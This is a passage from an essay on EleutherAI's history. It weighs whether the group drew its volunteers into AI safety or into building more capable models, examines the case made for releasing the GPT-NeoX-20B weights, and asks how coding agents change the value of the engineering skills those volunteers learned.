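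The written evidence about Gao starts later. By July 2021 the group had published an essay for alignment researchers on what ever-larger models meant for their field. Gao also posted on the Alignment Forum that year about how models trained by imitation misjudge their own certainty. With Kyle McDonell, Laria Reynolds and Biderman, he tested whether a language model could answer a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, an old idea for supervising capable AI. All of this came after the group had trained its first models but before it finished GPT-NeoX-20B. Black was planning an alignment company with Leahy by about spring 2021, also after GPT-Neo.

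EleutherAI said in its first-year retrospective that safety research had always been one of its main motivations, but it also described its beginning as a project for "a few bored nerds" who did not expect to get very far. The two accounts may be true of different members, or of the same members at different times. One regular found the server frightening because people would discuss a good test result and then joke about AI taking the Earth apart.

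Of the ten members who wrote personal reflections for that post, only Gao and Shivanshu Purohit mentioned alignment or safety, and Gao only listed it among the server's usual topics. The other eight wrote about curiosity, friendship or the excitement of attempting something so large. Leahy cared about safety but didn't mention it either, so the reflections don't identify everyone who cared about it.

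Prior interest best explains Leahy's move into safety work. The evidence for Gao and Black is also consistent with prior interest, but it leaves about a year in which the server could have changed their minds. Purohit turned to safety because of the server's focus on alignment, not its training code. People on the server encountered alignment every day, which was not true at BigScience.

### The same training for more powerful AI

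If building models did teach valuable skills, it also taught them to people who went on to make AI more capable. Ben Wang went on to language-model research at OpenAI, and many of the image researchers went to Stability AI. Among the authors whose work is known, more build models or infrastructure than work on safety. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast could reasonably conclude that EleutherAI trained more people who add to the problem than people who help solve it.

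Black and colleagues answered a related objection when they defended the release of the weights in an appendix to the GPT-NeoX-20B paper. They argued that the organisations pushing hardest for more powerful AI would gain little, because they had already built better models. They also repeated the group's 2021 argument that the most valuable knowledge had become public with GPT-3. They said anyone with enough money could handle the engineering, as several organisations had shown in the previous two years. They expected the release to help researchers with little funding most, including those who studied ethics and alignment.

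They added that limiting access to companies and governments would not prevent harm, because those institutions had the most power to misuse a language model. They also warned that their case depended "crucially on the particular circumstances of this release", so they were not arguing that every developer should publish its weights.

The argument about the weights holds up well. Black and colleagues counted GPT-NeoX-20B as only the 13th-largest language model of its type, and several companies had models more than ten times its size. A laboratory with one of those had no use for a weaker model, except perhaps for comparison.

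The claim is harder to defend if it covers everything EleutherAI published. According to the same paper, the makers of Jurassic-1, a commercial model much larger than GPT-NeoX-20B, had privately confirmed that they trained it on the Pile. Google's engineers used GPT-J's parallel layers in PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model announced in April 2022, and reported that this made training about 15 per cent faster. Leading developers therefore used EleutherAI's data and design ideas, though not its weights. The benefits were probably modest, because Jurassic-1's makers could have collected text themselves, and the ability to build a model like PaLM does not depend on a 15 per cent gain in speed.

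Some of the users with little funding were start-ups, such as Anlatan, that built products on the open models. These products posed little danger, but building them was not safety research.

This does not settle the objection about people. A company may want to hire the people who built GPT-NeoX-20B even if it already has a better model. Black and colleagues' second argument is also hard to reconcile with the idea of EleutherAI as a training ground. If many organisations can easily supply the engineering, the volunteers' skill was not rare and would not have given safety research much that it lacked. But if the skill was rare, training more people in it helped the companies that could pay most for it.

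Someone could reply that safety gains more from each recruit because so few people work on it. If ten people build more powerful models for every one who works on safety, a recruit increases the number of safety researchers by ten times the percentage that they would increase the other group. This is a fair point if the ratio between the two kinds of research is what matters, but it is less persuasive if safety researchers mainly need time, because a faster race would leave all of them with less.

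Programmes designed for safety have the same problem on a smaller scale. Clay estimated that about 30 of his 647 alumni, or 4.5 per cent, were at leading AI companies but not on their safety teams. EleutherAI's share is much higher, as one would expect, since anyone could join for any reason.

### What the skill is worth when AI writes the code

EleutherAI's volunteers learned by writing and debugging code, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs. According to The Cognitive Revolution's introduction to the Kidd interview, coding agents have begun to lower the engineering barrier to AI research. A newcomer in 2026 can ask an agent to split a model across GPUs, something the volunteers took months to learn.

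Employers still see value in experience despite automation. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that automation may raise the standard people have to meet. Experienced engineers were much better at using coding agents because they noticed bad design and told the agent what to fix. Beginners often accepted poor code that someone later had to rewrite. Over the next two to five years, employers expected to need fewer junior people to carry out technical work and more people who could choose good research questions and check what AI had produced.

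These impressions come from a small number of interviews, and MATS had not formally checked how well its similar 2024 report had held up. But the impressions fit the engineering record. Remembering Mesh TensorFlow's function names is no longer much use, but someone who knew GPT-NeoX-20B's design well enough to spot its unintended layer normalisation could also check an agent's work.

The interviews also suggest that contacts still matter a lot. Employers put the most weight on having worked with a candidate themselves or on hearing from a trusted colleague who had. Gao's first study at OpenAI fits this pattern, since both of his co-authors, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, had commented on drafts of the GPT-NeoX-20B paper. The leading companies were most open to outsiders with specific expertise. MATS gives the example of testing language models, and more of GPT-NeoX-20B's authors did that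 than any other kind of work.

The report recommends giving trainees access to shared computing clusters and large codebases, where they can practise working on a program with other engineers. Hallahan and others got much the same experience from working on GPT-NeoX in 2021. They started with small repairs that nobody else had time for, most of which a coding agent would now finish much faster than a beginner.
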